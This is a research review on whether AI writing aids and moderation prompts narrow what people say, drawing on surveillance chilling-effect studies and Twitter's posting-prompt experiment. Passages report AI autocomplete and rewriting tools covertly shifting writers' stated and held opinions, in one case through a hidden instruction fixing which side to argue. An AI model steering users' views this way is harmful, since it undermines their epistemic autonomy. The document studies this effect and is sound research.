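# Do AI writing aids and moderation prompts narrow what people are willing to say?

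## What narrowing means and how it can be measured

AI writing aids are programs that suggest, draft or rewrite text that a person then sends under their own name. Current ones run on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained to produce text. They are built into email programs, word processors and social media sites, and are also available through general chatbots. More than a billion people use ChatGPT, and writing remains among its leading uses, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Some platforms have also tried moderation prompts, messages that appear just before publication and ask the writer to reconsider. Both act on a text before any reader sees it, which is why researchers ask whether they narrow what people say in public.

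### Where a tool enters the writing

Autocomplete suggests the next words while a person types. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) built an autocomplete system for an experiment in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. When a participant stopped typing for 750 milliseconds, the editor sent the text so far to a server, where an LLM continued it. About a second and a half after the pause, a suggestion began to appear in grey, letter by letter, and continued until it was at least two sentences long. The participant could accept it word by word with the tab key, request another, or keep typing. Before the model processed the text, the server added an instruction, hidden from participants, specifying which side to argue. Two autocomplete tools can therefore look the same on screen but favour opposite sides.

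The timing of an AI suggestion matters as much as its content. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people about their writing sessions and analysed logs of 1,291 more sessions. Writers often started judging a suggestion before they had worked out what they wanted to say.

A drafting tool starts from much less text. In 2023 the petition site Change.org added a button that turns a short description of a cause into a full petition. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) used this change to study the effects of such tools. The model fills in whatever the description leaves open, such as the order of the arguments or the tone.

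Rewriting tools start with a finished text. LinkedIn offered one for its users' posts for more than two years before withdrawing it. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the risk with an invented post. A user writes that AI "might be a useful tool" for personalizing education, and the improved version urges everyone to "embrace the potential" of AI. The user finds it livelier and publishes it. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Roughly two-thirds of the writing requests asked for changes to existing text, a category that includes critique and summary, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Here's What People Actually Do With ChatGPT*.

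Drafting and rewriting differ by degree. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) gave their models one of three inputs: a number showing how much the writer agreed with a proposition, a few bullet points, or the writer's complete paragraph.

A posting prompt encourages people to reconsider a post before publishing it, but supplies no words. In the experiment behind *Reconsidering Tweets* (2021), people about to publish an offensive tweet saw such a prompt and could then revise the tweet, cancel it or send it unchanged. The prompt is a nudge, a design choice that makes one option more likely without forbidding any other. Autocomplete can also be a nudge, because it makes one continuation easier to write than the rest.

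### Silence, drift and homogenization

The word "narrowing" runs together three effects that need not occur together.

Silence means having a view and withholding it. *Self-Censorship Under Law* (Wang and Mayer, 2022) defines self-censorship as withholding or falsifying discourse "for fear of repercussion" and treats "chilling effect" as a synonym. But it helps to reserve "chilling effect" for a fall in lawful speech or inquiry caused by surveillance, rules or threats. Scholars have several theories of how this happens.

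Self-censorship is hard to measure because it leaves no published text. Wang and Mayer measured it indirectly, comparing how often Hong Kong users and a control group deleted old posts and mentioned sensitive topics. Sauvik Das and Adam Kramer measured it more directly in *Self-Censorship on Facebook*, because Facebook could detect typing that was never posted. According to The Independent, they counted an update as censored when someone typed more than five characters and did not share it within ten minutes. By that rule, 71% of 3.9 million users held something back within 17 days. The rule is broad, so it includes people who got bored or were interrupted as well as those who were afraid to post.

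Drift is a shift of many people's views in one direction. Directional bias is a model's tendency to move the texts it edits towards one side of an issue. A model can have a directional bias without causing drift, for instance if writers reverse its edits.

Homogenization means that texts by different writers become more alike. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) lists features in which they may converge, including claims, themes, examples and phrasing. Convergence in one of these does not imply convergence in the others. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) studied 61,565 programs that people submitted to 285 online contests. After ChatGPT's release, surface features of the code, such as variable names and data-loading routines, grew more alike, but the contestants' approaches to the problems did not. Burtch suggests that people specify what they care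 about and leave the rest to the model, so the rest converges. Prose may behave differently, since its wording and ideas are harder to separate, but the finding is a good reason not to assume that similar wording means similar thinking.

A small example shows how the three effects look in numbers. Suppose five people's views on a proposal, on a scale from 1 (strongly against) to 7 (strongly in favour), are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The mean is 4. The standard deviation, a common measure of spread, is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. The squared distances here are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, which average 2, so the standard deviation is about 1.41.

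| What happens | Published positions | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone publishes their own view | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4 | 1.41 |
| Drift: all move up by 0.5 | 2.5, 3.5, 4.5, 5.5, 6.5 | 4.5 | 1.41 |
| Homogenization: all move halfway to 4 | 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5, 5 | 4 | 0.71 |
| Silence: the people at 2 and 6 publish nothing | 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 0.82 |

A researcher who tracked only the mean would notice drift but miss homogenization and silence. Tracking only the spread would miss drift. It would also make it hard to tell homogenization from silence, where nobody has changed their mind, without counting how many people had stopped publishing.

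Real cases are harder to tell apart. If the people at 2 and 3 fall silent instead, the published mean rises from 4 to 5, just as it would under drift. If all five move halfway to 6, the mean also rises to 5 but the spread falls to 0.71, so drift and homogenization occur together. A tool that pulls every text towards the same fixed opinion might produce this last pattern, because it moves the people furthest from that opinion the most.

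The example also covers only stance, meaning how strongly a person or text supports or opposes a proposition. Five essays could keep their positions at 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and still open with the same sentence.

### Expressed and held views

The table lists what people publish, which can differ from what they believe. An expressed view is what a person writes, and a held view is what they believe and would say if asked in private. The economist Timur Kuran drew a similar line between public and private preferences, the private one being what a person would express "in the absence of social pressures" (quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*). Kuran attributes the gap between the two to social pressure. Writing tools can create the same gap without pressure, when a writer accepts a version somewhat stronger than their own opinion because it reads well.

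In the drift row, suppose a rewriting tool lifts all five texts by half a point but the writers' views stay the same. The published mean is then 4.5, while a private survey still gives 4, so readers get a false picture of opinion. If the survey also gives 4.5, the tool has changed the writers' views as well as their texts. These are different effects, whether or not they are harms, and a study has to measure both published texts and private views to tell them apart. Jakesch and colleagues had independent judges label the sentences that participants wrote, then surveyed the participants on whether social media is good for society. Survey answers are also a kind of expression, and people may shade them, but they are the closest most studies can get to what people think.

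Epistemic autonomy is a person's ability to form, revise and express beliefs through their own reasoning. It depends on how a person came to hold a belief as well as on whether their text matches it. The participants Bhat and colleagues interviewed felt fully in control because they could always edit the text, but the tool's suggestions gave them ideas that they went on to develop. Researchers who study autonomy have to decide whether such cases count as a loss of it.

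### Three measures

Researchers usually detect a change in the views people hold by surveying their attitudes before and after they write. In a study described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues asked people for their opinions weeks before the writing task and again after it. The gap makes it harder for participants to remember their first answer and repeat it. Surveys of this kind often include unrelated questions too, so that participants cannot easily guess the purpose and give the answers they think the researchers want. The size of a change has to be judged against the scale used, since half a point is an eighth of the range on a five-point scale and a twelfth on a seven-point one.

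Measuring the views a text expresses requires readers to judge it. Röttger and colleagues had UK adults rate paragraphs from 0 to 100 on qualities such as how extreme or confident the writer seemed, without telling them which paragraphs came from an AI. Readers misjudge human writing as well, so the informative comparison is between their ratings of the paragraph a person wrote alone and their ratings of the AI paragraph that the same person had the chance to edit. Jakesch and colleagues asked readers only to label each sentence as arguing that social media is good, bad, both or neither. Where they collected more than one label for a sentence, the labels agreed 84% of the time, which is respectable but also shows that judgments of stance depend partly on the reader.

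When there are too many texts for people to read, software can score them instead. Tsirtsis and colleagues scored each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by how closely it resembled posts that people had already labelled for or against. They then subtracted the original post's score from the edited post's score. If editing raises a post's score from 0.60 to 0.70, for example, the difference is 0.10. The average difference across posts on a topic is the editing model's directional bias on that topic.

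The standard measure of homogenization is the average cosine similarity of text embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar content tend to get similar lists. Corpus and colleagues used lists of 3,072 numbers for each petition. If each list is pictured as an arrow, cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows point the same way. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at a right angle, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It equals the sum of the products of the lists' matching numbers, divided by the product of the arrows' lengths. For example, with toy embeddings of two numbers each, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the products add up to 0.6 and both arrows have length 1, so the similarity is 0.6. Researchers compute the similarity for every pair of texts (five texts make ten pairs) and take the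 mean.

The resulting similarity score means little by itself. Petitions on Change.org had an average similarity of 0.240 before the AI tool arrived, while essays by students without AI had 0.788 in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026). This gap doesn't show that students are more conformist, because petitions concern anything from a local crossing to a war, whereas people who answer the same task produce similar texts with or without AI. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) makes this point about its participants, who all responded to one short story. The score also depends on the embedding model. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) compared random pairs of Reddit comments under three models and got averages of 0.924, 0.520 and 0.111. A score is therefore worth interpreting only as a change from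 a baseline measured with the same model on the same kind of text.

Even a change in measured similarity can mislead, because the score can rise when texts get longer. Liu and Shu cut 20,000 comments to their first ten words and found an average similarity of 0.904 under one of their models. When they kept the first 150 words of the same comments, the average rose to 0.968. AI assistance often makes texts longer; access to the Change.org tool added about 54 words to a median petition of 110. Liu and Shu therefore list the petition study among those exposed to the problem, but they did not re-run its data, and the finding may well survive. They propose two simple checks: compare only texts of similar length, and see how much of the trend remains when a random text of equal length replaces each original.

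Cosine similarity is also a poor guide to stance. Two texts can share a topic and much of their wording and argue opposite sides.

### Study designs

When an experiment assigns a tool at random, the groups differ on average only in whether they got the tool, so a later difference between them can be attributed to it. Jakesch and colleagues, for example, randomly assigned participants to an assistant that praised social media, one that criticized it, or no assistant.

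Researchers preregister a study by filing their hypotheses and planned analyses before running the analyses, which keeps them from trying many and reporting only the one that worked. Corpus and colleagues preregistered their main analysis but added the similarity analysis later. They disclose this, but it makes the similarity result somewhat weaker evidence than a planned one would be.

Platforms seldom assign features at random, so researchers can use a difference-in-differences design instead. It compares the change over time in a group that got the tool with the change over the same period in a group that didn't. Change.org gave its tool to the United States, Great Britain and Canada eleven weeks before Australia. If similarity had risen by 0.06 in the first three countries and by 0.01 in Australia (invented figures), the estimated effect would be 0.05. The method assumes that all the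 countries would have followed parallel trends without the tool. This can't be observed directly, but Corpus and colleagues checked that the trends were parallel before the launch. They also compare people by whether they had access to the tool, not by whether they used it. They estimate that the tool generated over half of the petitions in the countries with access, so the measured effect is an average across writers who used it and writers who didn't.

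## Surveillance studies: do people say less when they think they are watched?

Researchers studied self-censorship long before AI tools began to suggest words. Much of their evidence is about whether people search, read or post less once they believe that a government or company is watching. This evidence is relevant to writing tools because software that analyses a draft before publication is also a form of monitoring, though usually a far less threatening one.

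### Why people might hold back

Legal scholars have usually explained chilling effects by fear of punishment. The idea became prominent in the 1950s, when the US Supreme Court used it to strike down sweeping anti-communist laws. In the deterrence account that Frederick Schauer developed in 1978, a person who cannot tell what a vague law forbids stays silent rather than risk punishment. Privacy scholars such as Daniel Solove extended the account to other harms. Someone may avoid a topic because a record of it could leak, put them on a watch list or resurface when they apply for a job.

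The legal scholar Jonathon Penney thinks both versions assume that people calculate more than they do. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2025) instead proposes a conformity theory, in which people under threat and uncertainty fall back on what they take to be the norm, often without noticing. *Book review* (Chen, 2026) illustrates this with a bus stop, where no law requires passengers to queue, but they do, and anyone who cuts in can expect a scolding. In this theory, chilling produces speech as well as suppressing it, because people keep talking but say what fits the norm.

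Penney names four factors that strengthen the effect: observation, uncertainty, a threat aimed at the particular person, and the power of whoever is behind it. According to Chen, Penney finds that personal threats chill the most. Penney told Hendrix (2026), in *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship*, that deterrence theory is "largely weakened, not fully discredited", because it needs conditions that often don't hold, such as people knowing the law. Penney also suggests an evolutionary explanation, that ancestors who defied the group under threat were less likely to survive. This is hard to test, but the rest of the theory doesn't depend on it.

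Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann's spiral of silence theory (1974) holds that people fear isolation, so they keep quiet when they believe they hold a minority opinion. The opinion then looks rarer than it is, and more of its holders fall silent. This requires an audience but no surveillance. In *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (2026), Festic, Büchi and colleagues distinguish this mechanism from the effect of surveillance and summarize surveys with conflicting results. Hampton and colleagues (2014) asked 1,801 US adults about discussing government surveillance. Respondents were more willing to discuss it in person than on social media, and less willing anywhere if they thought most people disagreed with them. Oz and Yanik (2024) surveyed 484 Turkish users of X and found that people who felt watched were less willing to speak, while perceived majority opinion made no difference. Perhaps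 fear of social isolation matters most where the state is not the greater danger, but two surveys cannot establish that.

The accounts lead to different expectations about a mild posting prompt, one that carries no penalty.

| Account | What moves people | Expected effect of a mild prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Fear of punishment | None, unless writers suspect a hidden penalty |
| Loss of privacy | Fear of exposure | Some, mainly on sensitive topics, because the prompt reveals that software has read the draft |
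| Conformity | The perceived norm | Writers shift towards the norm that the prompt implies, even with nothing to lose |
| Spiral of silence | Fear of isolation | Silence among writers who take the prompt as a sign that most readers disagree |

*Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest, 2025) expresses the deterrence account as a mathematical model. Each person has a level of dissent they would like to express, δ, between 0 and 1, and chooses a level they actually express, a. An authority tolerates dissent up to τ and punishes any stronger dissent it observes, with severity ψ. It observes an act with probability ν + (1 − ν)a, where ν is the strength of surveillance, so stronger dissent is easier to spot. Each person maximizes β(1 − δ + a) minus the expected punishment, where β is their boldness, the weight they put on speaking as they wish.

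Suppose first that the penalty is the same for every offence. A sufficiently bold person whose wishes exceed the tolerated level speaks fully only if δ is greater than

(βτ + νψ) / (β − (1 − ν)ψ).

With β = 2, τ = 0.2, ν = 0.5 and ψ = 1, this threshold is 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.6. Someone who wants to express 0.4 retreats to 0.2, while someone who wants to express 0.8 expresses all of it and risks the penalty. A flat penalty therefore makes moderate critics hold back but does not deter the strongest ones.

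If the penalty grows with the offence, the pattern reverses. The most that anyone then expresses, provided it is above τ, is

½ × [τ + (β − νψ) / ((1 − ν)ψ)].

With ψ = 2 and the other values unchanged, this is again 0.6, but everyone up to 0.6 speaks freely and stronger critics tone themselves down to that level. Small offences bring light penalties and are hard to spot, so they are worth the risk. The same amount of fear can remove moderate criticism from a debate or remove the strongest criticism, depending on how penalties scale with the offence.

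A mild prompt corresponds to a severity close to zero. At ψ = 0.1 the flat-penalty threshold falls from 0.6 to about 0.23, so almost everyone who wants to go beyond 0.2 does so, and at a severity of zero nobody holds back. In the model, people respond to the severity they expect, so a harmless prompt could still deter a writer who suspects that a ban will follow. But if a prompt changes the behaviour of people who know it has no consequences, the cause must lie outside the model, in norms, embarrassment or second thoughts.

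Daymude and colleagues also simulated an authority that adjusts its policy by trial and error for a population of 100,000. When people were timid, the authority usually suppressed nearly all dissent while punishing hardly anyone. When people were bold enough at the start, the burden of punishing them all was too great, and the authority came to tolerate almost everything. These results follow from the model's assumptions and are not evidence about any real government, but they show that very little visible punishment may be enough to keep a population silent.

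### Searching and reading after Snowden

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, had leaked about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Because the news came suddenly, researchers could compare people's behaviour before and after it.

In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2014), Marthews and Tucker used Google Trends to track 282 search terms in eleven countries, after independent raters had judged how sensitive each term was. Penney (2016), who borrowed their design, gives their main result as a 5% fall in searches for certain sensitive terms. StatsChat's *Who’s afraid of the NSA?* (2014) described the change as small but definite, and present in the United States but not in other countries. It called the conclusion of some people on Twitter, that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words,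 a wild exaggeration. A later version of the study, with 41 countries, again found a fall.

Google Trends reports relative popularity, not the number of searches, and the first data ended in December 2013. People may also have become more careful without stopping, by moving their sensitive searches to another search engine. Festic and colleagues cite a study by Rosso and colleagues (2020) in which traffic to DuckDuckGo, a search engine that advertises its privacy, rose from June 2013.

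Penney's own study counted views of 48 English Wikipedia articles that matched terrorism keywords on a US Department of Homeland Security list, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". Together the articles drew over 81 million views from January 2012 to August 2014. To check that the topics were sensitive, Penney asked 415 online workers how likely they would be to avoid each one if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, which suggests mild unease.

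A plain comparison of averages cannot tell a sudden fall from a decline already under way. Penney therefore used an interrupted time series, which fits one trend line before the event and another after it:

views = starting level + (trend × month) + (jump × after) + (change in trend × months since June 2013) + error

"After" is 0 before the disclosures and 1 from then on, so the jump measures the immediate effect, and the change in trend measures any effect that builds up later.

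Monthly views fell immediately by an estimated 995,085, over 30% of the total for May 2013. War in Gaza had distorted the figures. The article on Hamas drew 928,533 views in November 2012 and 1,220,490 in July 2014, compared with about 72,000 in an ordinary month. Excluding that article, the drop was just under 25%. English Wikipedia as a whole lost about 15% of its views in June 2013, which leaves a drop of roughly 10 percentage points that surveillance could explain.

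Comparison articles strengthen the case but make the size of the effect less certain. Views of the 30 terrorism articles that people found most sensitive fell by about 26%. Views of articles about domestic security agencies fell by 19%, which was not statistically significant, and views of articles about infrastructure, such as bridges and port authorities, fell by only 2%. When Penney corrected for similarity between neighbouring months, the falls became 25% for terrorism and 7% for security agencies. The gap between those two groups is therefore 7 percentage points without the correction and 18 with it.

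Penney also argues that the chill lasted, because the trend in views turned from a monthly gain of about 41,000 to a monthly loss of about 26,000. The evidence for this lasting effect is weaker than the evidence for the immediate drop. The change in trend is statistically significant only with the Hamas article removed. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) also pointed out that the study counted only desktop views, at a time when readers were moving to phones. Penney answers that traffic to Wikipedia as a whole kept growing, but that total covers every platform, so it cannot rule out a shift from desktop to phones. Such a gradual shift could change the trend, though it would not easily cause a sharp fall in one month, and the comparison articles show no similar change in trend.

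The sceptics' best evidence also comes from the months after Snowden. *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* (Preibusch, 2015) followed US web users from May 2013 to January 2014 and found that interest in privacy rose briefly, then returned to its earlier level or below. Visits to web pages about privacy grew by 4% in the first week and later fell to as much as 13% below their starting level. Use of Tor, a network that hides where its users are, rose by up to 10%, but only from the third to the fifth week. The share of people searching for "privacy" rose by at most 0.003 percentage points in the first weeks, compared with a rise of 1.5 points in a day for searches about the royal baby when Prince George was born that July.

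Preibusch's data do not contradict the drop on Wikipedia, because people can stop reading about privacy and still avoid articles about terrorism. But the data make a permanent chilling effect less likely, since they suggest that most people soon stopped thinking about surveillance.

In any before-and-after study, something else that happened at the same time could have caused the change. Repeating the study around a different event helps to rule this out. Penney told Hendrix that later work with Danielle Citron found a similar effect in Google searches and Wikipedia traffic after the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, which had protected access to abortion. A coincidence specific to June 2013 could not explain both effects.

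### Posting under a real threat

Hong Kong's National Security Law, which took effect on 30 June 2020, concerns speech more directly and carried real penalties. It criminalized secession, subversion and related offences in broad terms. Within six months the authorities had arrested at least 100 people under it, and at least 24 of the arrests involved charges over speech. If fear of punishment silences people, the effect should be visible in Hong Kong.

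Wang and Mayer took archived tweets from 2019 and checked in 2022 whether they were still online. Among accounts that were still public, Hong Kong users had deleted 34.1% of their tweets, compared with 15.0% in a random control group. Deletion was also high in other cities, at 33.9% in Taipei, 28.6% in New York and 27.9% in Tokyo. Wang and Mayer suggest that people in Taiwan may also fear the law, which is written to apply abroad, but this can hardly explain the rates in New York and Tokyo. Hong Kong's rate was about 19 percentage points higher than the control group's, but only about 6 points higher than the rates in those two cities.

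People's actual posts are stronger evidence. Wang and Mayer collected about 7 million tweets by 1,500 Hong Kong users and counted words that Chinese chat apps are known to censor. The share of tweets containing them rose until the law took effect, then declined and did not recover. Talk of travel, food and music held steady. Part of the decline would probably have happened without the law, because the mass protests of 2019 had raised the starting point. Tweets about COVID-19 also kept falling, even during the huge wave of March 2022, perhaps because caution had spread to other subjects or because people had tired of this one. But the fall in political tweets looks smaller than it was, because the researchers downloaded the tweets in August 2022 and any political posts that users had already removed are missing from the earlier months.

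Counting keywords shows that a subject became rarer, but not which opinions about it disappeared or whether people stopped discussing politics altogether. Festic and colleagues summarize a panel survey of 504 Hong Kong residents by Mak and colleagues (2024), who found no direct chilling effect on expression on Facebook. Opponents of the government feared the law more, which led them to manage their privacy more carefully and engage more in politics. The keyword and survey findings could both be true if people moved from public posts to audiences they trusted, but neither study followed the same people across platforms.

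Laws that pose less of a personal threat seem to have less effect on what people say. Maaß and colleagues (2024), also in that summary, examined over 7 million comments on ten German Facebook pages before and after a law against online hate speech. The share of deleted comments rose slightly, but people did not comment less or in a different tone. This fits Penney's emphasis on personal threats, although simple deterrence would explain it too.

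### A randomized test in Switzerland

Stoycheff (2023) avoided the problem of coincidence by randomly assigning 540 US participants to see a notice about either data collection or content moderation. Festic and colleagues report that both notices provoked negative feelings, but only the data collection notice led to chilling effects. So people can resent moderation without saying less, at least when the notice isn't about something they have just written.

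Festic and colleagues ran the most thorough test. They studied "dataveillance", the automated, continuous collection and analysis of the traces people leave online. The 827 participants in their main analysis were representative of German-speaking Swiss internet users by age, gender and education. For six weeks in autumn 2023, they took part in a short session every three days, 19 in all. They believed the study was about online news.

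Each session began with a notification and a news article on a sensitive topic. By chance, participants got a version that drew attention to dataveillance 70% of the time and a version that did not 30% of the time. In one session, for instance, the control article described a new abortion ban in US states, while the other described women deleting period-tracking apps for fear that their data could be used against them. Chance decided anew at every session, so the researchers could compare each person with themselves. They then measured three things:

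- how comfortable the person would feel sharing an opinion on the topic online, from 1 to 5
- whether the person was comfortable searching for information on it, and pasted in a link to show the result
- whether the person answered a personal question about it or declined

The manipulation was weak. Participants rated their agreement with statements such as "My every move is watched online", averaging 3.77 out of 5 after the surveillance version and 3.69 after the control. The estimated difference was only 0.04 after accounting for differences between people and over time. Most participants evidently felt watched already, so an article could add little to that feeling. The surveillance version did not raise the average at all on two topics, online grooming and household electricity, and the researchers dropped them.

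All three outcomes nevertheless moved in the expected direction. Comfort with sharing an opinion fell by 0.17 points (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.21). This effect is clearly above zero but small, at about 4% of the scale's range. The odds of being comfortable with searching fell by 13%, and the odds of answering the personal question fell by 23%. For someone who started with an 80% chance of each, those chances would drop to about 78% and 75%.

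Differences that existed before the experiment were larger than the effect of the surveillance articles. Women's comfort with sharing opinions was 0.36 points lower than men's, about twice the articles' effect. Older and less educated people were also less comfortable. The articles did not affect any of these groups measurably more than others, so surveillance seems to add a little reluctance in every group, on top of the existing differences. The researchers estimate that the effect on sharing opinions ranged from about −0.50 to +0.17 across individuals, so some participants became slightly bolder. They call this rare response a "warming effect" and suggest that a threat to people's freedom can make them want to assert it.

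On scales from 1 to 5, the articles lowered comfort by 0.17 but raised the sense of being watched by only 0.04. If the sense of being watched caused the discomfort, a very small change in it had a fairly large effect. The general feeling of being watched may be too stable to shift much in one session, even when a particular topic starts to feel risky. The paired articles also differed in content. A story about period-tracking data could make a reader wary of discussing abortion by describing a concrete danger, as well as by reminding them of surveillance. Random assignment shows that the surveillance version caused the change, but not which part of it did.

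Comfort with posting an opinion is the closest of the three outcomes to writing, but also the least like behaviour. Participants had to paste a link for the search measure and give a real answer for the disclosure measure, but nobody had to post an opinion. A person who felt 0.17 points less comfortable might still publish the same things.

The experiment also doesn't show how long the effect lasts, since participants answered in the same session in which they read the article. If the effect accumulated, people who by chance received more surveillance articles should have ended up less comfortable overall. They were less comfortable with searching, but the differences for sharing opinions and for disclosure were not statistically significant. This is a weak test, because nearly everyone received a similar number of these articles. Comfort with sharing opinions rose by about 0.23 points in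 total over the six weeks, so repeated exposure did not make people less comfortable over time.

In spring 2024 the researchers held five focus groups with 33 of the participants. They had planned to compare people who had shown a chilling effect with people who had not, but found nobody for the second group, so they compared more affected participants with less affected ones. Most participants had not noticed that the articles came in two versions. One, whom the researchers call Nora, noticed a change in the notification but "didn't really think about it". This fits Penney's view that people adjust without deciding to, and is harder to explain as deliberate calculation.

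The researchers showed participants their own results, and most found them unsurprising. Some said they held back more in daily life than in the study, because they trusted the university running it. Festic and colleagues conclude that they probably underestimated the real effect. They may be right, since the experiment measures only what one more article adds for people who already feel watched. But participants made these comments to the people who ran the study, after learning what it was about, and people's accounts of their own caution can differ a good deal from experimental findings. In a Swiss survey by Latzer and colleagues (2020), between 20% and 45% of respondents reported chilling effects, depending on the activity.

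Other experiments have found little or no chilling effect. Stubenvoll and Binder (2024) taught 500 Austrian students, mostly women, about data collection and privacy protection, but the lessons did not change their behaviour. Those who learned facts about data collection reported less chilling over time. Penney cites an earlier experiment by Hermstrüwer and Dickert (2013), who saw little sign that the risk of embarrassing publicity made people conform and thought that privacy scholars had overstated the danger. But the participants had chosen whether to accept that risk, so those who accepted it may already have been conformists.

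### What carries over to AI assistants

An AI assistant meets some of Penney's four conditions. Software processes what the user types, the user seldom knows who might see it later, and the company behind the assistant is powerful. But there is usually no threat aimed at the user personally. The evidence from Switzerland suggests that being observed without such a threat would make people slightly more guarded, not silent. An assistant supplied by an employer who can read the logs is different, because the employer has power over the worker and could act on something the worker typed.

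The effect may depend on what reminds people that they are being watched. When Festic and colleagues tested their materials on 2,974 people, the articles made readers feel watched, but the notification about data use did not add to that feeling. Stoycheff's short notice did have an effect in the United States. Strycharz and Segijn (2024) found that chilling effects from advertising were more common among Americans than among people in the Netherlands, so the country may explain part of the difference between the results for the two notices. A line of small print about stored conversations might therefore have little effect, while a news story about leaked chats could have more.

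Chatbots may also make people speak more freely. The computer scientist Koustuv Saha argues that chatbots became popular partly because they seem private and free of judgment, so people ask them things they would be ashamed to ask a person. He warns in *The Risks of the 'Observer Effect' from Being Watched by AI* (2025) that this openness could vanish if users believe companies record and reuse their words. In his own research, some people who knew their social media use was being monitored posted less, showed less emotion and chose more "appropriate" language. Social media has a human audience, though, so these findings apply to chatbots only by analogy.

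People may confide in a chatbot and still withhold things from it, because the two theories concern different fears. The spiral of silence predicts that people will tell a chatbot more than they tell their friends, since it cannot shun them. Privacy concerns should still lead them to tell it less than they would tell a diary, because it may keep a record. An experiment could separate these effects by randomly assigning users to be told that their conversation will be deleted, stored or read by a person, and then asking everyone the same sensitive questions.

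Someone using a writing assistant has two audiences, the company that runs it and the people who will read the finished text. A user might trust the assistant with a furious first draft and ask for a version that is safe to send to a manager. The manager then never learns what the user thinks, even though the user hid nothing from the assistant.

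## Platform experiments: prompts before posting and removals afterwards

A posting prompt appears while writers can still change their draft, and the platform can record what they do next. In experiments with prompts, researchers can therefore measure how often people withdraw words they were about to publish, which they only infer in most surveillance studies.

### How a posting prompt works

Most prompts depend on a classifier, a program trained to sort texts using examples that people labelled. When the writer presses "post", the classifier scores the draft, usually from 0 to 1, for how likely readers are to find it offensive. If the score reaches a threshold set by the platform, the writer sees a prompt and can post the draft anyway, edit it or cancel it. Otherwise, the post goes out without a prompt.

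The threshold determines how many people the prompt interrupts. A draft that scores 0.65 triggers a prompt at a threshold of 0.6 but not at 0.7. A lower threshold catches more abuse but also interrupts more people who have written nothing offensive.

Some prompts need no classifier. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) evaluates a Reddit feature that lets forum moderators write their own rules. A rule might require every title to end with a question mark and remind anyone who forgets. Such a rule can't misjudge tone, because it only matches patterns, and the writer can see what to fix. But moderators could just as easily write a rule that matches a political word. The feature also lets them block a post outright, not just prompt the writer to change it.

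### Twitter's experiment

The largest experiment on prompts, *Reconsidering Tweets*, dates from 2021. Matthew Katsaros and two colleagues studied Twitter users for six weeks. Twitter employed all three researchers and funded the work. Only replies in English to another user could trigger the prompt, at most twice a day per person. When someone first wrote a reply that crossed the threshold for a prompt, the researchers randomly assigned that person to see prompts throughout the experiment or never see them. Each group had about 109,500 people.

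People posted 69% of the prompted drafts unchanged, revised 22% and cancelled 9%. Katsaros and colleagues compared 100 revised tweets with the original drafts and judged 37% of them less offensive, 60% equally offensive and 3% more offensive. Applied to 1,000 prompted drafts, these shares give the following result:

| What the writer did | Drafts | What readers saw |
|---|---|---|
| Posted the draft unchanged | 690 | The original |
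| Edited it and made it less offensive | 81 | A milder tweet |
| Edited it but left it equally offensive | 132 | A tweet about as harsh as the draft |
| Edited it and made it more offensive | 7 | A harsher tweet |
| Cancelled it | 90 | Nothing |

So writers posted 829 of the 1,000 drafts in a form at least as harsh as the original. Many edits were cosmetic, such as putting an asterisk in a swear word, abbreviating it or swapping one insult for another. Writers toned down about half of the other 171 drafts and did not post the rest.

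The 81 milder tweets changed mainly in tone. But the researchers coded how offensive each edit was, not what opinion it expressed, so they can't show that the opinions stayed the same. In an invented example from their coding guide, a writer who removes an insult also removes the tweet's only mention of Donald Trump.

The 90 cancelled drafts are harder to interpret. Some writers may have dropped the subject, while others may have typed a calmer reply a minute later. The researchers did not analyse the content of these drafts, so nobody knows how many contained an opinion that the writer never posted in another form.

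Over the six weeks, people in the prompted group posted an average of 5.80 offensive replies each, 6.4% fewer than the control group's average of 6.20. The prompt carried no penalty, so fear of punishment is unlikely to explain the difference.

The published averages allow a rough breakdown of the missing 0.40 replies per person:

- **Cancelled drafts:** People in the prompted group wrote about 1.94 drafts each that triggered a prompt. Cancelling 9% of them removed about 0.17 offensive replies.
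- **Milder wording:** Outside readers judged 34% of the revised tweets not toxic, which removed about 0.15 more.
- **Drafts never written:** The prompted group wrote about 0.12 fewer such drafts per person than the control group.

These add up to 0.44, close to the measured fall. Cancelled drafts therefore account for roughly two-fifths of the effect, milder wording for a third, and drafts people never wrote for the rest.

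The prompts seem to have changed some people's habits. Compared with the control group, 4.3% fewer people in the prompted group wrote a second draft that crossed the threshold, and 12.9% fewer wrote a fifth such draft. They may have become more considerate, or they may have learned which words trigger the prompt. Each prompt also had less influence than the one before, with people cancelling 11% of drafts at their first prompt and a smaller share at each later one.

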